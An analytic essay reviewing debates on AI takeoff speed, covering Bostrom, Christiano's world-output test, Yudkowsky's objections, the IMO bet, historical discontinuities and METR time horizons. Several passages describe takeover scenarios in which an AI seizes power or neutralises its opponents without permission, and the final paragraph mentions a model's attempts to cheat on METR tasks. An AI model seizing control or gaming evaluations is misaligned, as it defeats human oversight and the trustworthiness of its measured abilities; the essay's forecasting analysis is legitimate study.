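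In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one commenter asked why a machine would reach human level without already having read most of the internet. Developers would surely use any easy source of improvement as soon as they could. This happened with large language models, which companies trained on vast amounts of internet text well before the models could match people at most intellectual work. Hardware is a similar case. Bostrom noted that a program already using a supercomputer would be expensive to scale up.

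A fast takeoff could still happen without an overhang if effort increased enough. Bostrom expected a promising project to attract more people and money, and later to do most of its own research. The same commenter agreed that effort would increase, but pointed out that it also increases in many projects that never come close to rivalling the rest of the world. Bostrom gave no estimate of how much effort the crossover would require.

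Benthall argued that there are limits to how far an AI can improve by rewriting itself. He took prediction as a test case, since most intelligent work depends on it. An AI can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. After that, it needs new data from the world to predict better. These limits are real, but Benthall did not estimate how far current systems are from reaching them. They apply to an AI working alone, whereas an AI company can supply its systems with more chips and data. Benthall did not regard the argument as decisive.

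### When the clock starts and stops

Bostrom's definition works best if an AI reaches human level in everything at about the same time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports Tobias Baumann's view that AI will more likely surpass people in some areas while remaining behind in others. For example, an AI might pass a typical adult at writing in year 0 and at programming in year 3, but become able to manage a long project only three days before it becomes strongly superintelligent in year 10. Its takeoff would last ten years, seven years or three days, depending on which ability marks the start.

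If measurement starts only when an AI matches people at everything, the AI will already be far better than people at many things. A reading-group commenter made a related point in Bostrom's defence, arguing that a machine with a computer's speed and memory is superhuman overall once it reasons as well as a person. This makes a short takeoff more plausible under Bostrom's definition, but only because much of the progress happens before measurement starts. In a note, Bostrom conceded that a system might not reach his levels at any sharply defined point.

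The end point is no easier to identify, because nobody can give all of humanity an intelligence test and compare the result with a machine's. Chalmers instead required a superintelligence to exceed the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Without a common scale, we can't tell whether his standard is higher or lower than Bostrom's.

Both terms in the formula depend on how intelligence is measured. A computer that becomes twice as fast can calculate twice as many square roots in an hour but may forecast the weather only slightly further ahead, so its intelligence doubles by one test and barely changes by the other. The effort needed for each unit of improvement, and therefore recalcitrance, also depends on the test. In his equations, Bostrom in effect measured intelligence by how much the system can contribute to its own improvement. This is sensible for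 modelling feedback, but it doesn't show when the system has surpassed humanity in other respects.

The boundaries between the bands are also loose. A three-week takeoff falls between Bostrom's "days" and his "months", though in the next chapter he counts weeks as fast. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the same institute, called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days, and slow if it took years or decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate in Bostrom's scheme and fast in theirs.

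### Measuring useful work instead of time

Vojta Kovařík argued in *Redefining Fast Takeoff* that takeoff speed should be measured by how much useful work humanity could do on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, between human-level AI and superintelligence, not by calendar time. In Kovařík's view, time matters because people can use it to solve that problem. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* grew out of discussions at a 2019 MIRI summer programme.

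If AI tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, a ten-day takeoff would allow almost three years' worth of work at the old pace. In another of Kovařík's examples, the first human-level AI consists of simulated people who keep their human values. Superintelligence might follow within days, but people could remain in control because the simulations would be doing humanity's work at high speed. This example assumes that the simulations can be trusted, which is a large part of what alignment research would have to establish for other kinds of AI.

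Kovařík suggested counting safety papers or adding up human economic output during the interval, but he called both measures anecdotal and hoped somebody would find a better one. A commenter said this would be hard because people can become far more productive in a crisis, as factories did during the Second World War. Nobody can therefore say in advance how much work a given period will allow, and nobody knows how much work alignment needs. A thousand papers might be ten times too many or too few, and a count would not distinguish useful papers from useless ones.

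The commenter concluded that people should simply want more calendar time, which is reasonable as long as the amount of work needed is unknown. Calendar time also matters more for politics than for technical research, since faster programmers would not make a parliament or a treaty negotiation a hundred times faster. Kovařík's measure is better for judging whether researchers could finish the technical work, and Bostrom's is better for judging whether governments could respond.

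### Whether intelligence compounds

Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, design ability keeps pace with intelligence. Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance requires this and also requires the design work itself to get easier. Thorstad (2024) challenged both assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

Chalmers supported his thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He thought the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing helped create the computer and the average person designed nothing of comparable importance. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argued that Chalmers confused intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.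 Thorstad is right that the example cannot support a claim about many generations of machines.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott had also objected that intelligence approaches a limit if each gain is much smaller than the last. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers pointed out that his argument defines each new generation as more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount. This definition rules out such shrinking gains within the argument, but it does not show that anyone could build such a series of machines. Chalmers accepted that a critic could still question that premise.

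Thorstad gave several general reasons to doubt it. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs unusually strong evidence. Good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. Chips and energy run into physical limits. A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. For example, if engineers eliminate nine-tenths of a program's running time but cannot shorten the rest, the program runs only ten times faster.

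Rapid growth can also stop. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead. But none of these reasons shows where AI progress would slow down. If it slowed only after a thousandfold gain, the world would still have gone through an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad's most specific criticism is of the 18-month doubling time in Bostrom's example. Bostrom took it from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, combined with advances in software. His example requires constant effort, but Thorstad cites an estimate that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom had acknowledged in a note that effort rose, and suggested that software advances might make up for it.

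Thorstad concluded that recalcitrance had been rising, but the eighteenfold increase in effort does not show this by itself. Bostrom's formula defines recalcitrance as effort divided by the absolute gain in intelligence. If the number of transistors doubles every two years for 43 years, the yearly gain in transistors becomes about three million times as large. Effort grew eighteenfold, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen steeply, though not quite as steeply as Bostrom assumed.

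Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. If every doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, the later doublings took eighteen times the effort of the early ones for the same gain, so recalcitrance rose. Thorstad points out that transistor counts grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in weather forecasting, protein folding, and chess and Go ratings.

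The game ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the rating scale is logarithmic. A 400-point lead gives a player odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same history can support Bostrom or Thorstad, depending on whether one measures intelligence by rating or by odds. Thorstad reasonably asks people who expect an intelligence explosion to choose a scale and then show that a large gain on it would give machines the powers they predict.

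François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, doubted that intelligence could compound inside a single machine. In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and surroundings. He also thought that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. Improving one mind would then achieve little unless its surroundings improved too. He regarded science as an existing self-improving system, since its discoveries provide better tools for research, but judged its progress to be roughly linear even though the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially.

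Chalmers had already answered similar objections about bodies and culture in his 2012 reply. He wrote that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, developers can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. AI systems can also use the books and software people have produced. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine would be isolated, but it makes the speed of a takeoff depend partly on how quickly laboratories, factories and other institutions can change.

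Chollet's argument about science is harder to answer. One possible reply, based on Yudkowsky's argument from recursion, is that science has never improved scientists' brains. Better minds might accelerate research as more people and better tools have not. But they might also face the same growing difficulty, and the history of science cannot show which would happen. Chollet's judgement that progress is linear also requires a scale for the importance of discoveries, which is as hard to define as a scale for intelligence.

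## Christiano's test of how fast world output doubles

Bostrom defines takeoff speed by the time between two levels of ability that nobody knows how to measure. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a test that needs only estimates of world output, which economists already produce. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling.

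World output would have to grow by an average of about 19% a year to double in four years, and by 100% to double in one. It has been growing by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) to come before a two-year doubling (about 41%).

The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year interval in which it at least doubles, so without this condition every takeoff would count as slow. The test applies only if output eventually doubles within a year, since otherwise neither label fits.

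The table below applies the test to two invented economies, both of which start with an output of 100.

| Year | Growth in A | Output of A | Growth in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 15% | 133 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 25% | 166 | 5% | 116 |
| 5 | 40% | 232 | 8% | 125 |
| 6 | 60% | 372 | 15% | 144 |
| 7 | 100% | 744 | 100% | 288 |

Economy A more than doubles between the end of year 1 and the end of year 5, so its takeoff is slow. Economy B grows by only 36% in the four years before it doubles in a single year, so its takeoff is fast. Yet A is larger than B throughout and finishes with more than two and a half times B's output. The test measures how much the economy has already changed by the time growth becomes extreme, not how soon that growth arrives.

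Christiano first thought that a fast takeoff in this sense would be more abrupt than anything in economic history. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked this against estimates of world output going back to prehistory. World output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, but it had never before doubled within four thousand years. It probably also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, without having doubled within any earlier 24,000-year period. Christiano accepted the correction, although he doubted the figures, which are sparse for such early dates.

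### Why Christiano expected a slow takeoff

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that slightly worse AI will come before extremely powerful AI, because it is easier to build. The second is that slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. If both are true, AI will push growth to perhaps 50% a year before it pushes growth to 100%. Christiano guessed that the gap would be years, not months or decades.

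He supported this with an argument about investors. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could probably have raised half as much to train a weaker AI that transformed many industries, and collected the profits. The more powerful system could arrive first only if investors overlooked this enormous opportunity. Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it.

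The second premise is the weaker one. A car that drives itself 99% of the time may still need a paid driver, so most of the economic benefit arrives only with the last 1%. Christiano responded to such worries by arguing that developers try to make each system as useful as they can and will look for jobs an imperfect AI can already do. He acknowledged that nuclear weapons were a major exception to his argument, and in 2018 he still gave a fast takeoff a 30% probability.

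As with Bostrom's bands, whether takeoff is slow or fast affects how people should prepare. Astral Codex Ten advises people who expect a slow takeoff to focus on preparing governments and companies to steer a series of new technologies, and those who expect a fast one to focus on getting safety methods right in advance.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky responded to the essay in a text chat in September 2021 and then debated Christiano directly. He complained that the test did not describe his forecast. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, so economists would never record a year of extraordinary growth. If the AI converting the solar system into something else counted as output, Yudkowsky would predict no four-year doubling before that.

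He also denied that useful early AI would show up in world output. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and spent the rest of the time waiting for permission to sell it. Building houses was illegal in many places, and would be even if an AI designed them. An AI might be able to drive cars safely years before regulators allowed it on the roads. But an AI about to seize power would not wait for approval, he argued, so the economy could look normal until it did.

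Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips offered plenty of room for improvement, and that it was unlikely every country would obstruct all of them. He added that AI did not have to spread through every business. Google alone was already about 1% of the American economy, and he forecast that Google and its peers would grow to 10% or 20% of it.

He also asked why AI would overtake human researchers so abruptly. If AI steadily became more useful for research, it would overtake them when it was about as productive as they were. AI capability might then take about a year to double. The next doublings might take six months and then three, but they would not start at ten seconds. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough for this comparison to mean much. Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff was very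 likely if people refused to use AI for research, or could not, and then started using it all at once.

Yudkowsky was right that the test leaves out his reasons for expecting a sudden takeoff. He thought that AI might cross a threshold beyond which its abilities became far more general or its improvements began to compound. But the test captures one disagreement, because Christiano expected the economy to change dramatically before the most dangerous AI arrived and Yudkowsky did not. However, only Christiano's forecast can be confirmed in time for anyone to learn from it. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, but said that his own view did not rule it out.

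### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore looked for a disagreement that events could settle sooner. In November 2021 they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold under contest conditions. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem.

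They bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or one "bit" of evidence. Without a gold medal, the evidence would favour Christiano by only 92 to 84, about an eighth of a bit. Some commenters thought a single question deserved much less weight, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's mind very little, since neither man had studied the subject carefully.

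In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported results at the gold-medal level. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not entered the contest but had tested its model on the same problems. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers and awarded 35 points out of 42 for five perfect solutions (Google DeepMind, 2025). Christiano had explained on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that the AI had to exist before the contest. He later confirmed that the market should resolve to "yes", which meant Yudkowsky had won. *GDM also claims IMO gold medal* noted that both systems failed the sixth problem. This was the hardest problem by Christiano's rule, so his more confident prediction did better than his main one.

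Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He also warned that the bet had little to do with whether progress is smooth in fields that attract heavy investment. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving in 2021, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* noted that the 2025 contest had five easy or medium problems and one exceptionally hard one, and argued that solving the easier five mainly showed that AI had become more reliable. The result is good evidence that Christiano underestimated how soon AI would be able to do difficult mathematics, but weak evidence about how world output will grow.

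### Objections to measuring output

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI Impacts' study of historical precedents, argued that world output is a poor guide to the events that matter most, particularly the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Economic growth may lag years behind AI's abilities, because companies must design products, build factories and replace established competitors. A political or military takeover might take less time. It might also require only one very capable AI, even one that cost a million dollars a day to run and was far too expensive to replace ordinary workers.

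Kokotajlo described how the test could mislead in either direction. In one scenario, AI improves gradually and many companies earn large profits from it, so everyone is alarmed well in advance. But new technology takes several years to spread, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% when much more advanced systems arrive. Takeoff is fast by the test despite the ample warning. In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's largest data centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI neutralises its opponents, but its high cost and the restrictions on its use hold back the economy. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so takeoff is slow by the test although humanity has already lost control.

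Kokotajlo also cited European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output had hardly begun to accelerate. A commenter replied that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.18% for the world. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example. The exchange suggests that output in the most advanced countries would give an earlier warning than world output, though still not early enough for a takeover within weeks.

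Kokotajlo preferred to judge a takeoff by whether people would see smaller failures first, whether they would take the risks seriously, how varied the AI systems would be, how many projects would share the lead and how much the world would already have changed. These questions are more useful to anyone planning a response but, as he acknowledged, much harder to answer with a number. Two people could watch the same events and disagree about the answers.

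Measured world output also depends on how statisticians combine different goods. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100, half of it for things AI can make cheaply and half for things it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper and the rest 10% cheaper, the basket costs $50, and the same income buys twice as much. If AI makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs about $45, and the same income buys only 2.2 times as much. A very large difference in technology therefore has little effect on measured output as long as some goods remain expensive. Official statistics update the basket as people's spending changes, but goods that become almost free may then count for very little.

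Even smooth progress can count as a fast takeoff. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts very small and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until shortly before it dominates. Christiano replied with a simple model in which total output is the sum of human and AI output. The table below applies the model, assuming that human output grows by 3% a year.

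| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output in the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 194% | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 97% | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 4-fold | 49% | 1.7-fold | Fast |

In all of these cases, AI output grows by the same factor every year, so it never jumps. The test's result changes when that factor reaches about 3.2. Christiano guessed that revenue from general AI systems was then growing between twofold and fourfold a year, a range that includes both results. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by his test, to between 40% and 50%, but most of this came from cases near the boundary. His probability of a much more abrupt change had fallen below 10%.

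Christiano thought that takeoff would be slower in the real economy than in this model, because people and AI working together can produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. Another commenter expected this advantage to be negligible, since a fully automated process need not wait for people. Christiano also thought that some reasonable measures of output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on how much value they assign to AI's work on AI research.

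Short timelines make a fast takeoff more likely for a different reason. Suppose the first one-year doubling will begin two years from now. The four-year interval before it includes two years of ordinary growth that have already happened, so output would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years for takeoff to count as slow. Rob Bensinger, describing what he took to be Yudkowsky's view, similarly said that a slow takeoff requires AI that can double the economy over four years without leading to superintelligence in that time. Anyone who expects superintelligence very soon will therefore usually predict a fast takeoff by this test, even if they expect no sudden jump in AI's abilities.

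### The dispute over the word "slow"

Christiano's term "slow takeoff" caused further confusion because some people took it to mean decades of gradual progress. He has compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution happening ten to a hundred times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took 150 years, a slow takeoff would take between 18 months and 15 years, which most people would not call slow.

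Raemon, who writes on LessWrong, criticized the term "slow takeoff" in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff would take more calendar time than a fast one, but it might take less. In a smooth takeoff, each generation of AI helps build the next, while a sudden takeoff might follow years in which AI contributed little to its own development. Raemon expected policymakers to make the same mistake and prepare for the wrong situation. Astral Codex Ten, which had also used "slow takeoff", later agreed with Davidson that the term was a misnomer.

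Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and invited readers to vote on these and other pairs. The suggestions included "long" and "short", "continuous" and "discontinuous", "economic" and "atomic", and "tortoise" and "hare".

The term "smooth" is also a problem, because a smooth takeoff can be very short. One commenter imagined that AI becomes transformative when trained with 3 × 10^33 computing operations, and superintelligent at 10^34. Developers might cover that threefold difference in a year just by buying more chips. Another commenter wanted to drop the labels and ask whether power would be concentrated in one project or spread across many, since this is often why people care about takeoff speed.

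The best suggestion was to replace pairs of words with a starting point, an end point and the expected time between them, because one person uses "slow" to mean more than ten years and another uses it to mean more than six months. The commenter who proposed this wanted to know how long governments would have between noticing that extremely powerful AI was coming and the arrival of AI systems that could take over the world. That interval is hard to measure, but nobody would mistake it for a forecast of when AI will arrive.

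### Growth and the test in 2026

Annual growth in world output would have to rise about sixfold, from 3% to 19%, and stay there for four years to produce the doubling that Christiano's test requires. At the 20% threshold that Nordhaus used for an economic singularity, output would slightly more than double in four years. At Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth, it would double every 2.6 years.

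These thresholds identify when growth has become extraordinary, but they do not replace Christiano's test, which concerns what happened beforehand. An economy that grew by 30% in one year and 3% in each of the next three would pass Davidson's threshold but would be only 42% larger after four years. Economy B in the first table passes both thresholds in the same year that it doubles.

In 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 57% chance of a slow takeoff on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), which uses Christiano's criterion. On Kiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), they gave only a 43% chance that any four-year doubling would happen before 2050. A slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling, so the two figures are consistent only if many forecasters expected it after 2050 or assumed,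 when answering the first question, that a one-year doubling would eventually happen. On a third question, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), forecasters gave a 58% chance that output would grow by at least 30% in one of the fifteen years after human-level AI. Many of them evidently thought that human-level AI might arrive without explosive growth soon afterwards.

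A four-year doubling takes four years to observe, so economists have looked for earlier signs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators, mostly from American data, and updates them every month. Three come from a list of six that Nordhaus proposed in 2021. The lab left out the other three because they were hard to measure or explosive growth might either raise or lower them. For example, capital per unit of output might rise as companies build data centres and then fall as automated factories become more productive.

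For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to pre-2020 data, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates the values that would have been normal since 2019 if the indicator had stayed near its 2010 level. A current value in the top 5% of the simulated range counts as strong evidence of takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence. A value in the bottom 20% counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

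| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information equipment's share of all business equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its whole supply chain |

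The lab concludes that there is no decisive evidence of takeoff. Two indicators are in the strong category, but both were already rising before recent advances in AI. The lab compares them with their 2010 levels, so an old trend can produce a high score just by continuing. The lab chose this rule because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. If all twelve indicators had stayed near their 2010 levels, chance would put two or three of them in the mild or strong categories on average. Five are in those categories now, but none of the five measures growth in output or productivity.

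One possible reason is that organisations change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, steady economic statistics are weak evidence about how capable AI has become, and world output might never double within a single year. Their argument is strongest for AI that people must choose to adopt, and applies less well to the case that worried Yudkowsky, an AI that acts without anyone's permission.

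## Whether AI capabilities jump ahead of their trend

AI's abilities can jump while the economy grows smoothly, so anyone who expects a sudden takeoff needs a way to test for jumps in the abilities themselves. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years earlier the progress arrived than it would have if the previous trend had continued.

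Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine then raises it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and anything longer "large". It calls a jump "robust" if the researchers judge that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departs from it.

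Counting in years lets us compare bridges with explosives, but the result then depends on how fast the old trend was. If the record had been rising by 40 units a year, the same machine would have been exactly on trend.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts looked for inventions with a reputation for suddenness, chose measures on which each might stand out, and collected historical data. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, described the ten events that caused large and robust jumps:

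| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
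| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached by a human-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
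| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 32% of the trends it examined. It regards this as something like an upper bound for technology in general, because it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The average rate of such jumps was about 0.1% per trend per year, but that figure is hard to apply to a modern technology because some of the histories cover thousands of years with very little data, and most of the jumps came after 1800.

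Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a ten-year jump. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of earlier winners.

Some of the jumps resulted from smooth progress on a different measure. Aeroplanes became steadily faster after 1903, but they could not set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ships. Grace points out that someone tracking rockets could have predicted the missile jump in the same way. AI could produce a similar jump. An AI agent might work a hundred times as fast as a person for years but make too many mistakes to replace anyone. Once it became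 reliable enough to take over a job, that job would get done a hundred times as fast.

A trend can also bend, meaning its rate of progress changes and stays changed. Grace found a sharp bend in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one bend coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace called the link between bends and jumps a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

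### Arguments for a jump in AI

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reviewed the reasons AI might be more prone to jumps than other technologies. It found none of them convincing but considers the question open.

One argument for a jump, which Yudkowsky used in 2008, starts from how much more humans accomplish than chimpanzees. AI Impacts replied that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not science or industry, and that early humans may not have been dramatically better at surviving and reproducing. Developers who aim directly at scientific ability should come across weaker versions of it first. This reply is less convincing for language models, which acquire many abilities as by-products of learning to predict text, so an ability that nobody trains for could still arrive unexpectedly.

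Another argument is that AI research might cross a threshold beyond which improvements sustain themselves, like the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. AI Impacts noted that such a feedback loop would steepen the trend but not, strictly, make it jump, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. Like Hanson, it doubted that the loop would be exceptionally strong. But if the loop were strong enough, progress measured only once a year would appear to jump.

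The first atomic bomb, which also used a chain reaction, is a poor model for AI. According to Grace, by the time physicists understood that the bomb was possible, a huge project to build it was already worthwhile, and the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. By contrast, people have anticipated advanced AI for decades, and companies have increased their spending on it over many years.

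A technology might also become much more useful once it passes a threshold. AI Impacts imagined that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they were vastly more powerful for their weight but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. The reasoning resembles Christiano's argument about investors, and it fails if nobody knows where the threshold is.

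AI could also jump ahead of its trend if it lacked only one simple idea, like the missing insight in Bostrom's argument. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things without causing large jumps. If deep learning already is the missing idea, the remaining step is probably gathering enough hardware, which usually happens gradually. The argument was stronger when AI systems could do little, because current systems already do much of what a missing idea was supposed to make possible. Such an idea would now have less to add, although it might still matter for tasks that current systems do badly.

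The ability to copy an AI is a weaker reason to expect a jump. Once a human-level AI exists, its developers can run it on many machines, but those machines will probably already be running an AI that is only slightly worse.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the best-known measure of AI progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it in four steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes:

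1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b). P is the chance of success, t is the human time and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
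4. The time horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h.

If b is 1 and the time horizon is two hours, the model succeeds at two-thirds of one-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks. These lengths are how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish much faster. The success rates are averages across tasks, so a model may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

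METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and published new estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measure again and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest doubling time is about 3.6 months, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

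| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Original tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026 tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

With both the original tasks and the January ones, the doubling time is shorter in more recent periods, which suggests a bend in the trend. Part of the change comes from the tasks themselves. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the original tasks and 131 with the January ones, although METR measured mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

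The evidence for a jump is much weaker. Ryan Greenblatt had thought much larger training runs might bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only about a quarter of that. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

The next candidate was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its horizon was about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the trend predicted about eight hours, so Opus 4.6 was roughly two and a half months ahead of it. But the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have been below the trend or far above it. Cotra had forecast in January that the best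 model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

The interval was so wide because METR had few long tasks. In the January collection, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took at least eight hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long, so METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours". The November tasks extend the range, but the human times for very long tasks are still partly estimated. METR (2026) also found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

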